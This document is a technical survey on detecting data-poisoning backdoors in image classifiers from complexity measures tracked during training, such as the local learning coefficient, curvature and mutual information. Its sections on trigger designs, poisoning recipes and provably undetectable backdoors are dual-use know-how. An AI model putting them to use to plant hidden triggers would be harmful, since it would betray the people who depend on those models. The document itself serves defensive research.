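# Detecting backdoored neural networks from complexity measures recorded during training

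## Backdoors, training trajectories and what separation means

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a neural network shows only when its input contains a particular signal, the trigger. On all other inputs, the network performs about as well as a clean model, which is one trained the same way without tampering. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning. They alter some of the training examples, and the network learns the backdoor during ordinary training.

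*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, places most existing defences after training. But anyone who saves copies of the network during training can compute a measure of complexity for each copy. If the resulting curve differs when the training data contain a backdoor, it could serve as a test. It would also matter when in training the difference is largest, and whether that depends on the trigger and the type of network.

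### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the first demonstration on handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, added a bright pixel or a small pattern in one corner, and gave the copies a label they chose. When they used the single pixel to make the network misread one digit as another, its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and it gave the chosen wrong label to more than 99.9% of the triggered images. Checking the network on clean validation images would therefore not reveal the backdoor.

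Most later work uses small colour photographs. The running example comes from Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who use CIFAR-10 in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes of 5,000 each. They take 10% of the images in each class, stamp a small patch on them and relabel them as class 0 (airplanes). Of the 5,000 patched images, 500 were already airplanes, so 4,500 change label and class 0 grows to 9,500 images, more than half of them patched. They then train ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on the modified dataset for 120 epochs (passes through the data).

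The network learns the patch because the loss rewards it for doing so. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the training objective as a sum of two terms:

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j), \tilde{y}_j)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, $L$ is the loss on one example, and the tilde marks altered images and their labels. To make the second term small, the network has to classify a patched frog as "airplane" (class 0). Only the patch supports that label, so the network learns to associate the patch with class 0, even though the attacker has not changed the training algorithm.

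The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, here 10%. Guo and colleagues also define a rate for each class, which here is about 53% for class 0 and zero for the others. The two rates can differ by a factor of ten for the same images, so it matters which one a paper reports.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that receive the attacker's chosen output. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, exclude test images that already belong to the target class. Otherwise, a network without a backdoor would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 just by classifying those images correctly. The definition varies somewhat across papers. For instance, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, count a success only if the network's confidence exceeds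 0.85.

### The trigger families

The patch in the running example, often called the BadNets trigger, overwrites the same few pixels in every poisoned image. It is easy for a person to spot and apparently easy for a network to learn.

Chen and colleagues spread the trigger over the whole picture instead. They mix a pattern $k$ (a cartoon cat, or random noise) into the image $x$ at a blend ratio $r$, giving the poisoned image $r k + (1-r) x$. A small $r$ keeps the pattern faint. Success rose with the ratio, so the attacker can poison at a small ratio and attack later at a larger one. In their face-recognition experiments, 115 blended images in a training set of around 600,000 were enough for a success rate above 80%.

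Warping distorts an image without adding foreign content. In *WaNet* (2021), Nguyen and Tran displace a coarse grid of points by small random amounts, interpolate a smooth distortion of the full image, and apply the same distortion to every poisoned example. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 94.15% accuracy on clean images and 99.55% attack success. Networks trained only on clean and warped images tended to learn pixel-level artefacts of the procedure rather than the warp, so Nguyen and Tran also trained on images with other random warps and correct labels. They assume an attacker who controls the whole training process, whereas Liu and colleagues assume one who can only poison the data, so results reported under the name WaNet may not involve the same method.

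A frequency-domain trigger changes an image at particular levels of detail. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) describes one such attack, FTrojan. It separates colour from brightness, rewrites the colour channels as sums of waves with a discrete cosine transform, strengthens one middle and one high frequency by a fixed amount, and transforms back. This makes tiny pixel changes across the entire image. FTrojan succeeded 98.78% of the time on average over several datasets.

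All of these are usually dirty-label attacks, in which the altered images carry wrong labels, so someone looking through the training set might notice a frog labelled "airplane". A clean-label attack avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class. This is harder because of the two-term loss. A patched airplane labelled "airplane" is easy to classify without the patch, so learning the patch does little to reduce the loss. When Turner and colleagues tried it, attack success exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes, even at 25% poisoning. They then distorted the airplanes slightly before adding the patch, so that the airplanes would be hard to recognise and the network would rely on the patch. The 2023 paper *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* includes a version without the distortion, which needs more poisoned samples to work.

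Clean-label attacks can now succeed with very few poisoned images. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports up to 95.72% attack success on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images, or 0.04% of the training set. Liu and colleagues poison 1,250 images (25% of class 0) in their main clean-label experiment and 5,000 in their patch experiment. Results at a 10% poisoning rate are therefore weak evidence about the traces a careful attacker would leave, particularly for a measure that averages over the training set.

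### Trajectories and the stages of training

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network's parameters at some point in training. A trajectory is the series of values of one measure at successive checkpoints of a single training run. Liu and colleagues divide the run into four stages. In early learning, the network fits the data rapidly and also learns a simple trigger. The transition comes once it has learned most features of the classes. During compression, it discards detail that does not help with the task, and in convergence it settles.

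They place the transition near the peak of the information that the last hidden layer carries about the input. The stages are therefore defined by position on that curve rather than by fixed numbers of epochs. A run with a different learning rate may reach the peak earlier or later, so a comparison of two networks at epoch 20 can end up comparing one network's transition with the other's early learning. Using the four stage names for other measures is a convenience, and those measures may not all peak or change direction at the same time.

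The evidence covers four families of measures. The local learning coefficient measures the effective dimension of a solution, based on how fast the volume of nearby low-loss parameters shrinks as the loss tolerance tightens. Curvature measures how steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their current values. Mutual information measures how much information a layer's internal representation carries about the input and about the prediction. For individual examples, the loss measures how well the network currently fits each image, and the gradient measures how strongly that image influences the parameter update.

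### Separating examples and separating models

"Separation" can mean deciding whether a single image is poisoned (example-level detection) or whether a network has a backdoor (model-level detection). The question about training trajectories mainly concerns model-level detection, but much of the evidence concerns example-level detection.

Turner and colleagues provide a simple case of the example-level kind. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to compute the loss on each image in a training set where 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned. This ranking is useful if someone can inspect those 300 images manually. But a clean training set also has 300 highest-loss images, so the ranking alone does not distinguish a poisoned dataset from a clean one. That requires knowing what the highest-loss images look like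 in a clean dataset.

The same caution applies to trajectories. Liu and colleagues compare the curves for patched images with those for clean images of class 0, and the curves for class 0 with those for the other classes, inside one backdoored network. A gap between the curves shows that the network processes the patched images differently. It does not show that the network could be distinguished from clean networks, where class 0 may differ from the other classes without any backdoor. Existing defences also detect poisoned samples more often than backdoored models. In their table of 27 defences, Wu and colleagues mark a dozen or more as detecting poisoned samples and only one, Neural Cleanse, as detecting whether a model has a backdoor.

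A common metric for both tasks is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). At the model level, it is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. Suppose that at some checkpoint a measure gives three backdoored networks the scores 9, 6 and 4, and three clean networks the scores 7, 3 and 2. Of the nine possible pairs of a backdoored and a clean network, the backdoored network scores higher in seven (three with the 9, two with the 6 and two with the 4), so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A perfect measure has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an expected AUC of 0.5. An AUC well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means that backdoored networks tend to score lower, but a defender can use it only if the direction is known in advance and stays the same from one attack to the next.

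Repeating the calculation at every checkpoint shows when in training the measure separates best. Model-level evidence requires training many networks, because each network supplies only one score for a model-level AUC. In the running example, the 5,000 poisoned and 45,000 clean images from a single network give 225 million pairs for an example-level AUC. Setting a threshold and estimating how often it would raise a false alarm requires even more networks.

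### The data on which a measure is computed

Nearly every measure depends on data as well as parameters. For example, the loss and its curvature both depend on which images are used to compute them. These can be the poisoned training set, clean held-out images, or triggered inputs.

In the running example, a network that classifies clean images well but ignores the patch might give a patched frog a 1% probability of being an airplane, which is a cross-entropy loss of about 4.6. The 4,500 relabelled images are 9% of the training set, so they add about 0.41 to the average training loss. Most of that 0.41 disappears once the network learns the patch, but the loss on clean held-out images never included it. A defender who computes the loss on clean data alone therefore leaves out the second term of the training objective, which is the term that learning the backdoor reduces. The backdoor can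 still affect clean-data measures, but only indirectly, through whatever the network had to change elsewhere to accommodate it.

The average loss on the poisoned training set does include the term, weighted by the poisoning rate. If only 20 images were poisoned, even a loss of 4.6 on each would add less than 0.002 to the average.

Triggered inputs give the clearest signal, but a defender is least likely to have them, because only the attacker, or a researcher who planted the trigger for an experiment, knows what the trigger is. Liu and colleagues plot curves for poisoned images alone, which requires separating those images beforehand. These curves are good evidence about what happens inside the network, but a defender could not plot them without first solving the example-level problem of identifying which images are poisoned.

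### Three positions of the defender

The measures a defender can compute depend on who trained the network. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), describes three situations in which backdoors arise: the victim uses someone else's dataset, computing platform or model. For training trajectories, it is more convenient to sort cases by what the defender has once training is over.

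A defender who trains the network on a dataset of doubtful origin is in the best position. They have the full training set, including the poisoned examples, and can save as many checkpoints as storage allows, but they do not know the trigger. They can use all four families of measures and, given trustworthy data, train further networks for comparison.

A second defender pays somebody else to train the network and receives checkpoints along with the final version. Li and colleagues do not treat this case separately, but it is a natural extension of their platform scenario, in which the customer submits a clean dataset and the platform secretly alters it. The customer has the clean data but not the altered data, so the measures have to be computed on clean images. Guo and colleagues assume a malicious trainer can use a special loss function that helps embed the backdoor, and Gu and colleagues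 assume the trainer can set the parameters by hand. Such a trainer could also supply fabricated checkpoints, unless the customer can verify them.

The third defender has only the final model, perhaps downloaded from a public repository. They can still compute the curvature or the local learning coefficient for that model, but they cannot observe anything that happened earlier in training and then faded.

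Trajectory measures therefore require one of the first two positions. Li and colleagues point out that defences designed for a user with little control also work for a user with more, so someone who runs the training can also apply every detector built for finished models. A trajectory measure justifies saving the checkpoints only if it finds backdoors that those detectors miss, or finds backdoors sooner or with less computation.

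## What theory predicts about the complexity a backdoor adds

A complexity measure recorded during training can reveal a backdoor only if learning the backdoor measurably changes the network's complexity. Two natural guesses about the size of that change contradict each other.

A backdoored network has to respond to the trigger as well as classify ordinary images. The extra behaviour should take extra capacity, so the network should be more complex than a clean one. But the increase may be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between two training runs. The patch in the running example is about the simplest feature in the dataset and always appears with the same label, so a network that already separates frogs from airplanes may need only a tiny adjustment to respond to it.

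Existing theory gives some support to each guess. Most of it covers linear classifiers and single neurons rather than networks like ResNet-18, so it is more useful for predicting where and on which data a signal should appear than how large it will be.

### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, formally define the second task that a backdoor adds. They consider a learner that picks a classifier from a class $\mathcal{H}$ to separate two kinds of input. They assume that some classifier $h^*$ in $\mathcal{H}$ labels every input correctly, that the learner minimizes training errors, and that the attacker's patch does not change the true label of an ordinary input.

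The memorization capacity is the largest number $k$ for which there are $k$ non-overlapping, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ with the following property. For every way of assigning labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$ to the sets, some classifier $\hat h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\hat h(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1,$$

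where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs. In words, it counts how many sets of irrelevant inputs the class can label arbitrarily while making no mistakes on ordinary data. It never exceeds the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.

For backdoors, Manoj and Blum count only the sets that an attacker can produce by patching inputs from the non-target class. They prove that an attack exists if this capacity is at least one, and that no attack meets their success conditions if it is zero. If the capacity is $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ triggers at once. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates these results. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs depends on the VC dimension and the desired success rate but not on the amount of clean data, so the poisoning rate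 can be very small in a large dataset.

Suppose that inputs have three coordinates and that the third is always zero in ordinary data. A linear classifier computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$, so $w_3$ has no effect on ordinary inputs and is spare capacity. An attacker whose trigger sets the third coordinate to 1 can use $w_3$ to control the label. More generally, if ordinary data occupy $s$ dimensions of a $d$-dimensional space, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least $d - s$ against triggers that add a fixed pattern. In another example, where the data fill a convex region with no gaps, the linear classifiers considered have a capacity of zero.

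This capacity depends only on which classifiers are available before training starts, so it is the same for a clean and a backdoored ResNet-18, and recording it at checkpoints would not distinguish them. In the toy case, though, only the poisoned data constrain $w_3$. This suggests that a measure of the trained model's effective dimension, such as the local learning coefficient, should rise a little on the poisoned training set and need not change on clean data. The inference comes from a three-coordinate example, and real images rarely leave a direction completely unused.

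In other settings, the backdoored classifier is more complex. Manoj and Blum consider classifiers on the interval from 0 to 1 that switch between two labels a limited number of times. Mislabelling one point inside a correctly labelled stretch requires two more switches, so a classifier with three switches becomes one with five.

They also prove a result about the size of the weights. Suppose a linear classifier can separate the clean data with a margin $\gamma$, and the trigger moves an input by no more than $\gamma$. If the learner caps the length of the weight vector at $1/\gamma$, then with enough poisoned examples no permitted classifier fits the whole training set with the required margin. The learner must either allow larger weights or leave some training loss. A defender could measure both, but would need to know what values to expect from clean data.

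Manoj and Blum also found leftover loss in a small experiment on handwritten digits. They used adversarial training, which fits a classifier to the worst small perturbation of each image, and the training loss under perturbation rose with the share of poisoned images. This loss is close to a model-level signal because it gives one number for a whole training run. The supporting theorem assumes that the learner knows the set of possible triggers, which a defender generally does not.

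### Backdoor learning curves

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, studied how readily a classifier picks up a backdoor as the poisoned examples gain weight. They train a classifier with parameters

$$w^*(\beta) = \arg\min_w \; L(\text{clean}, w) + \beta\, L(\text{poisoned}, w) + \lambda\, \Omega(w),$$

where $\Omega$ penalises large parameters and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that regularization. At $\beta = 0$ the poisoned examples have no influence, and at $\beta = 1$ they count as much as clean ones. The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test images against $\beta$. Its slope at zero becomes a score between −1 and 1:

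$$\text{backdoor learning slope} = -\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial \beta}\right|_{\beta=0}\right).$$

A score near 0 means that a little poison barely changes the loss on triggered images, and a score near 1 means that the loss drops steeply. Each point on the curve represents a separate, fully trained classifier, so despite its name, the curve does not show change over training time. How fast a network learns poisoned examples from one epoch to the next is a different quantity, which researchers measure from the losses of individual examples.

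Cinà and colleagues applied the method to linear classifiers and support vector machines on pairs of classes, such as airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10, usually with 10% of the training data poisoned. Weaker regularization, more poison, and larger or more visible triggers all made the curve steeper. They also found a range of settings with strong regularization in which a classifier stayed accurate on clean images but did not learn the backdoor. Stronger triggers narrowed this range.

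In the neural network experiments, they fine-tuned pretrained ResNets on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They treated larger networks and more training epochs as higher complexity.

| Network | Poisoned share | Epochs | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 95.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 97.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 10 | 72.0% | 97.8% |
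| ResNet-50 | 5% | 50 | 80.7% | 98.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 10 | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 15% | 50 | 95.1% | 98.9% |

At 5% poisoning, the larger network was much more vulnerable. At 15%, the gap shrank to about six percentage points, and the number of epochs hardly mattered. The effect of epochs is also hard to interpret, because a longer run gives the network both more passes over the poisoned images and more opportunity to become complex. The slope was nearly useless here because, when estimated with the smallest step in $\beta$, it was between 0.995 and 1 for all eight networks, even though attack success ranged from 42% to 95%.

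These results concern how complexity affects vulnerability, but detection depends on whether learning the backdoor makes the model more complex. Cinà and colleagues tracked the length of the weight vector as $\beta$ increased. In linear classifiers it generally grew, except for the digit pair 5 and 2, where the clean classifier was already complex and its weights did not grow when it learned the backdoor. A support vector machine with a flexible kernel and weak regularization also learned the backdoor without this growth, but the growth reappeared when they made the kernel behave more like a linear one.

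The extra complexity appeared in models with little spare capacity. A ResNet-18 that can fit all of CIFAR-10 probably resembles the flexible kernel more than the linear classifier, which would make a backdoor harder to detect from total complexity. Cinà and colleagues did not test this. They restricted the measurement to models with a convex training problem, because the importance of a weight in a deep network depends on its layer.

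### How the strength of the trigger changes the signal

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) worked out how the trigger used in training affects a linear model in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They assume two classes of Gaussian data with opposite means and the same covariance, dimensions that grow in proportion to the number of examples, and a regularized model such as logistic regression. The attacker takes a fraction of the training set from one class, adds $\alpha v$ to each example and flips its label, where $v$ is a unit vector and $\alpha$ is the training strength. They also assume that $v$ is nearly unrelated to the direction that separates the classes, which is plausible for a small patch.

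At test time the trigger has a fixed strength, as it would if the attacker could only use a sticker of a certain size. A stronger trigger during training might seem to help the attacker, but attack success rises to a peak and then falls. For the squared loss, the model's average weight along the trigger direction is approximately

$$\frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive and do not depend on $\alpha$. This is largest at $\alpha = \sqrt{B/C}$. A ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poisoning showed a similar peak.

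A classifier needs very little weight to detect a strong trigger. The proof uses a classifier with weight $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ along the trigger. As the trigger strength $\alpha$ rises from 100 to 10,000, this weight falls from 0.1 to 0.01, but the shift it produces in a poisoned example's score grows from 10 to 100. The poisoned examples therefore become easier to classify even as the weight shrinks towards zero. Flynn and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a loss such as the logistic loss, the trained parameters converge to those of a model fitted to the clean examples alone.

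This convergence matters more for detection than the peak does. The same proof implies that the loss on the poisoned examples goes to zero, so a test trigger as strong as the training trigger works almost every time. With a strong enough trigger, a classifier in this model can therefore have parameters arbitrarily close to the clean ones and still contain a working backdoor, which a complexity measure would miss.

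The signal can also be small at ordinary trigger strengths. Flynn and colleagues split the variance of the model's score into parts, using two CIFAR-10 classes and 5% poisoning. The direction that separates the classes accounted for 79.9% and the trigger for 0.46%. Random error from the finite training set accounted for 19.7%, more than forty times as much as the trigger. Clean accuracy doesn't help detect the backdoor either, because it rises with the trigger's training strength.

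### One nonlinear unit

A linear model cannot build a dedicated detector for the trigger, and a neural network can. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analyse the smallest model with this ability:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{b}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c.$$

The squared term responds strongly to inputs far out along the direction $u$. The data again come from two Gaussian classes, and the model minimises the squared error with unlimited data. Seddik and Seddik compare a linear model, where $b = 0$, with a model whose $u$ is the best direction for detecting the trigger. Choosing $u$ by hand idealises training. When they trained all the parameters by gradient descent, the learned direction reached 60% to 95% of the maximum possible overlap with the trigger.

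Let $q$ be the fraction of one class that the attacker poisons. If the trigger is hidden, meaning unrelated to the difference between the classes, the strength $\alpha$ needed for a given success rate is proportional to $q^{-1/2}$ in the linear model and to $q^{-1/4}$ in the model with the squared term. An attacker who poisons one-hundredth as many examples therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the nonlinear one. This is because the linear weight along the trigger grows like $q\alpha$ and a triggered input multiplies it by $\alpha$, so the trigger's effect on the output grows like $q\alpha^2$. The coefficient $b$ of the squared term grows like $q\alpha^2$ and a triggered input multiplies it by $\alpha^2$, so its effect grows like $q\alpha^4$.

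Of the recent results, this one best supports a complexity signal. $b$ is exactly zero without poison. A little poison moves it away from zero in proportion to $q$, but changes clean accuracy only in proportion to $q^2$. If each class mean lies 1.5 noise standard deviations from the midpoint, the trigger is 5 standard deviations long, and the attacker poisons 1% of one class, solving the equations gives $b \approx -0.07$ and a linear weight of about 0.46. The attack then succeeds about 68% of the time, compared with 14% for the linear model, and clean accuracy stays near 93% in both.

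A defender who could measure $b$ would detect this backdoor easily, because any nonzero value would reveal it. A clean image classifier has no such zero baseline because it already uses many nonlinear features, so one more of modest size may not be noticeable. The result is therefore more encouraging for a measure that isolates individual directions in the network than for one that sums complexity over all of them.

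In Flynn and colleagues' Gaussian analysis, attack success peaks and then falls as the trigger gets stronger. Seddik and Seddik's Gaussian analysis has no such peak because it uses the same trigger strength in training and at test time. Flynn and colleagues also find that the attack works best along directions in which the data vary least. Seddik and Seddik write that triggers are more efficient along directions of large variance, but their formula divides the trigger by the variance of the data, which makes triggers more efficient along low-variance directions. The most efficient triggers should therefore lie along the directions about which clean data give a complexity measure the least information.

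Seddik and Seddik's image experiments are weaker evidence than the dataset names imply, because they used Gaussian data sampled with means and covariances estimated from pairs of classes, rather than the images themselves. For two MNIST digits with $q = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 1$, attack success was 97% with the squared term and 15% without it. They also report that backdooring an actual network took a weaker trigger when the network learned its features than when its features were frozen.

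### A single poisoned example

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one poisoned example can be enough to backdoor a model. The attacker does not know the individual training examples but knows the size of the training set, a bound $R$ on the length of every clean input, the learning algorithm and its regularization, and a bound on the model's output. Attacking linear regression also requires querying the trained model, and attacking multi-layer ReLU networks also requires a bound on how quickly the output changes near the poisoned example.

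The theorem for linear classification uses a poisoned example in a random direction. In high dimensions, this direction is almost perpendicular to every clean example, so the clean data do little to cancel the poisoned example's effect. If no clean example has a cosine similarity above $\tau$ with the poisoned one, a length somewhat above $n\tau R$ is enough, where $n$ is the size of the training set and $R$ is the maximum length of a clean example. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with 50,000 examples of 3,072 coordinates each, $\tau$ would have to be roughly 0.09. The poisoned example would then be more than 4,000 times as long as $R$, which is impossible for an image with ordinary pixel values. Peinemann and colleagues report that far smaller poisoned examples gave 100% success on real datasets.

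If the clean data have zero mean and zero variance along the poisoned direction, the poisoned and clean linear models give the same outputs on clean inputs, so no complexity measure computed from those outputs can distinguish them. More generally, for linear regression and deep networks, the gap in expected clean loss between the best possible poisoned and clean predictors shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

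On the poisoned training set, the size of the signal depends on how extreme the poisoned example is. One poisoned image in 50,000 adds almost nothing to the average loss once the network fits it. Under a squared loss, however, an example of length $r$ adds about $r^2/n$ to the curvature along its own direction. At the worst-case length above, that is several hundred times the largest curvature the clean data could produce. A small number of poisoned examples can therefore produce a large signal if each one is extreme. This is an inference, and Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detection outside their study.

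### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors provably leave no usable signal in the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. They assume that a malicious party performs the training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that backdoors in a different class of networks can be undetectable even to a defender with unlimited computing power.

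| Theorem | Networks covered | What the defender can examine | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier | Outputs on chosen inputs | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Models trained on random Fourier features | Weights, training data and training randomness | A lattice-related learning problem is hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | ReLU networks with one hidden layer of random features | Weights, training data and training randomness | A planted-structure problem (sparse PCA or planted clique) is hard |
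| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep feedforward networks that meet three constraints | The full description, including all weights | None for undetectability |

The last row has three fairly specific constraints. The first layer is a frozen matrix of random Gaussian numbers that compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ outputs. The later layers never turn small changes into very large ones, or large changes into very small ones. The inputs are integers from a bounded range.

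Bogdanov and colleagues also use "backdoor" in a different sense. Their malicious trainer holds a secret change that can be added to any input and leaves the output almost the same, rather than forcing the network to output a chosen class. They rely on a cryptographic assumption only for the claim that nobody without the secret can efficiently find pairs of inputs with such similar outputs.

A backdoor that is undetectable in this sense can still change the distribution of trained models. The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored distributions, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event, is at most of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. If this distance is $\epsilon$, any test flags backdoored models at most $\epsilon$ more often than honest ones, so its AUC cannot exceed $\tfrac12 + \epsilon - \tfrac12\epsilon^2$. For $\epsilon = 0.1$ the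 limit is 0.595, slightly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Whether watching training escapes the theorems

The backdoors in the white-box theorems appear to be undetectable during training as well as at the end. This does not follow from undetectability alone, which is a claim about finished models. In general, a trajectory contains more information than its last checkpoint, so it could reveal a backdoor that is invisible at the end.

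In those theorems, the malicious trainer runs the honest algorithm on the honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. Every checkpoint is then a function of the data $D$ and the randomness $r$, and so is any measure computed from the checkpoints:

$$\text{trajectory} = g(D, r).$$

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no efficient algorithm can tell honest randomness from malicious randomness, even when the defender sees the random numbers. An efficient measure therefore cannot have different trajectories for the two, because anyone could then take the data and the random numbers, rerun the training, compute the measure and tell them apart. This holds for the local learning coefficient, curvature or any measure invented later, provided that computing it takes polynomial time.

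A similar argument applies to the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, and it is not limited to measures that can be computed efficiently. The malicious trainer changes only how the first layer is drawn. That layer stays frozen, and the rest of training follows the honest procedure. Applying the same procedure to two distributions cannot increase the total variation distance between them, so the bound for the finished model also holds for the whole series of checkpoints.

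These theorems concern finished models, and extending them to training trajectories is an inference. It does not apply to the black-box theorem, because a defender with checkpoints can examine far more than outputs. Nor does it cover a ResNet-18 trained end to end, which has neither frozen random features nor a frozen random first layer. The attack also requires a trainer who controls the randomness, so a defender who trains the network with self-generated random numbers does not face it. A customer who pays someone else to train the network does, and receiving genuine checkpoints would not help. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the randomness and demand a proof that the trainer used it correctly, though producing such a proof currently takes much more computation than the training itself.

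The argument does not cover ordinary data poisoning, because the attacker changes $D$. The patched and relabelled images make the poisoned dataset distinguishable from the clean one, so a function of the data can differ between the two. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably not be undetectable, because existing defences can find statistical traces of the poisoned examples in a network's internal representations.

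A trajectory signal is therefore possible but not guaranteed, because averaging over the training set can still hide a faint trace. There is also no proof that poisoning must leave a detectable trace. Peinemann and colleagues describe designing provably undetectable poisoning triggers as an open problem.

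## The local learning coefficient through training

In the three-coordinate example, the poisoned data constrained a weight that the clean data left free. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures roughly how many directions in parameter space the data constrain, and how tightly. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) defined the LLC, showed how to estimate it, and tracked it while training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their networks had no backdoors, but the running example uses the same architecture and dataset.

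### Volume scaling

Suppose training has reached parameters $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss $L$. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. The LLC describes how fast this volume shrinks as $\epsilon$ decreases.

With a single parameter and the loss $w^2$, the values of $w$ within tolerance satisfy $|w| < \epsilon^{1/2}$, an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. With the loss $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$, and the LLC is 1/4. Tightening the tolerance by a factor of 10,000 makes the first interval 100 times shorter but the second only 10 times shorter. The second loss requires less precision in $w$, and in this sense its solution is simpler. A parameter that has no effect on the loss contributes zero to the LLC.

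For a general model, as $\epsilon$ approaches zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}(-\log \epsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a positive integer. If $d$ parameters each add their own squared term to the loss, then $\lambda = d/2$. Neural networks have lower values because they contain many directions along which the loss barely changes. When $m = 1$, halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$, so the LLC is the number of extra bits it takes to specify the parameters each time the tolerance halves. Curvature alone would miss some of this. At the origin, $w_1^4 + w_2^4$ and $w_1^2 w_2^4$ both have zero curvature in every direction, but their LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4.

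The same network can have different LLCs on the poisoned training set and on clean images. The LLC also reflects how hard a behaviour is for a particular model to implement, which may not match how simple the behaviour looks. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model that can represent either a very simple function or a random lookup table. The simple function has an LLC of 1/2, while the lookup table has an LLC of only 1/16. Similarly, a patch in the corner of an image looks simple, but it could add a little or a lot to the LLC of a ResNet-18.

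### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead perturb the parameters at random and record how much the loss rises:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left[\,\mathbb{E}\,L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\right], \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{\log n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples and $L_n$ is the average loss on them. The expectation is over parameters sampled with probability proportional to

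$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right),$$

which favours low loss and, through $\gamma$, closeness to $w^*$.

This recovers the exponent $\lambda$ if the volume within an excess loss of $\epsilon$ grows as $\epsilon^\lambda$. The density of volume at $\epsilon$ is then proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}$. Weighting it by $e^{-n\beta\epsilon}$ gives a gamma distribution with mean $\lambda/(n\beta)$, and multiplying the mean by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$. For CIFAR-10, $n$ is 50,000 and $n\beta$ is about 4,621, so an average rise of 0.01 in the loss corresponds to an LLC of about 46.

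Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) supplies the samples. It works like ordinary training with added noise:

1. Start at the checkpoint $w^*$ and compute the average loss over the whole dataset.
2. Draw a random batch $B$ of examples and record its loss at the current parameters $w$.
3. Change the parameters by $\frac{s}{2}\left[-n\beta\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma(w^* - w)\right] + \xi$, where $s$ is the step size and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with variance $s$.
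4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, and discard the early part of the run, before the recorded loss levels off.
5. Average the remaining recorded losses, subtract the loss at $w^*$, and multiply by $n\beta$.

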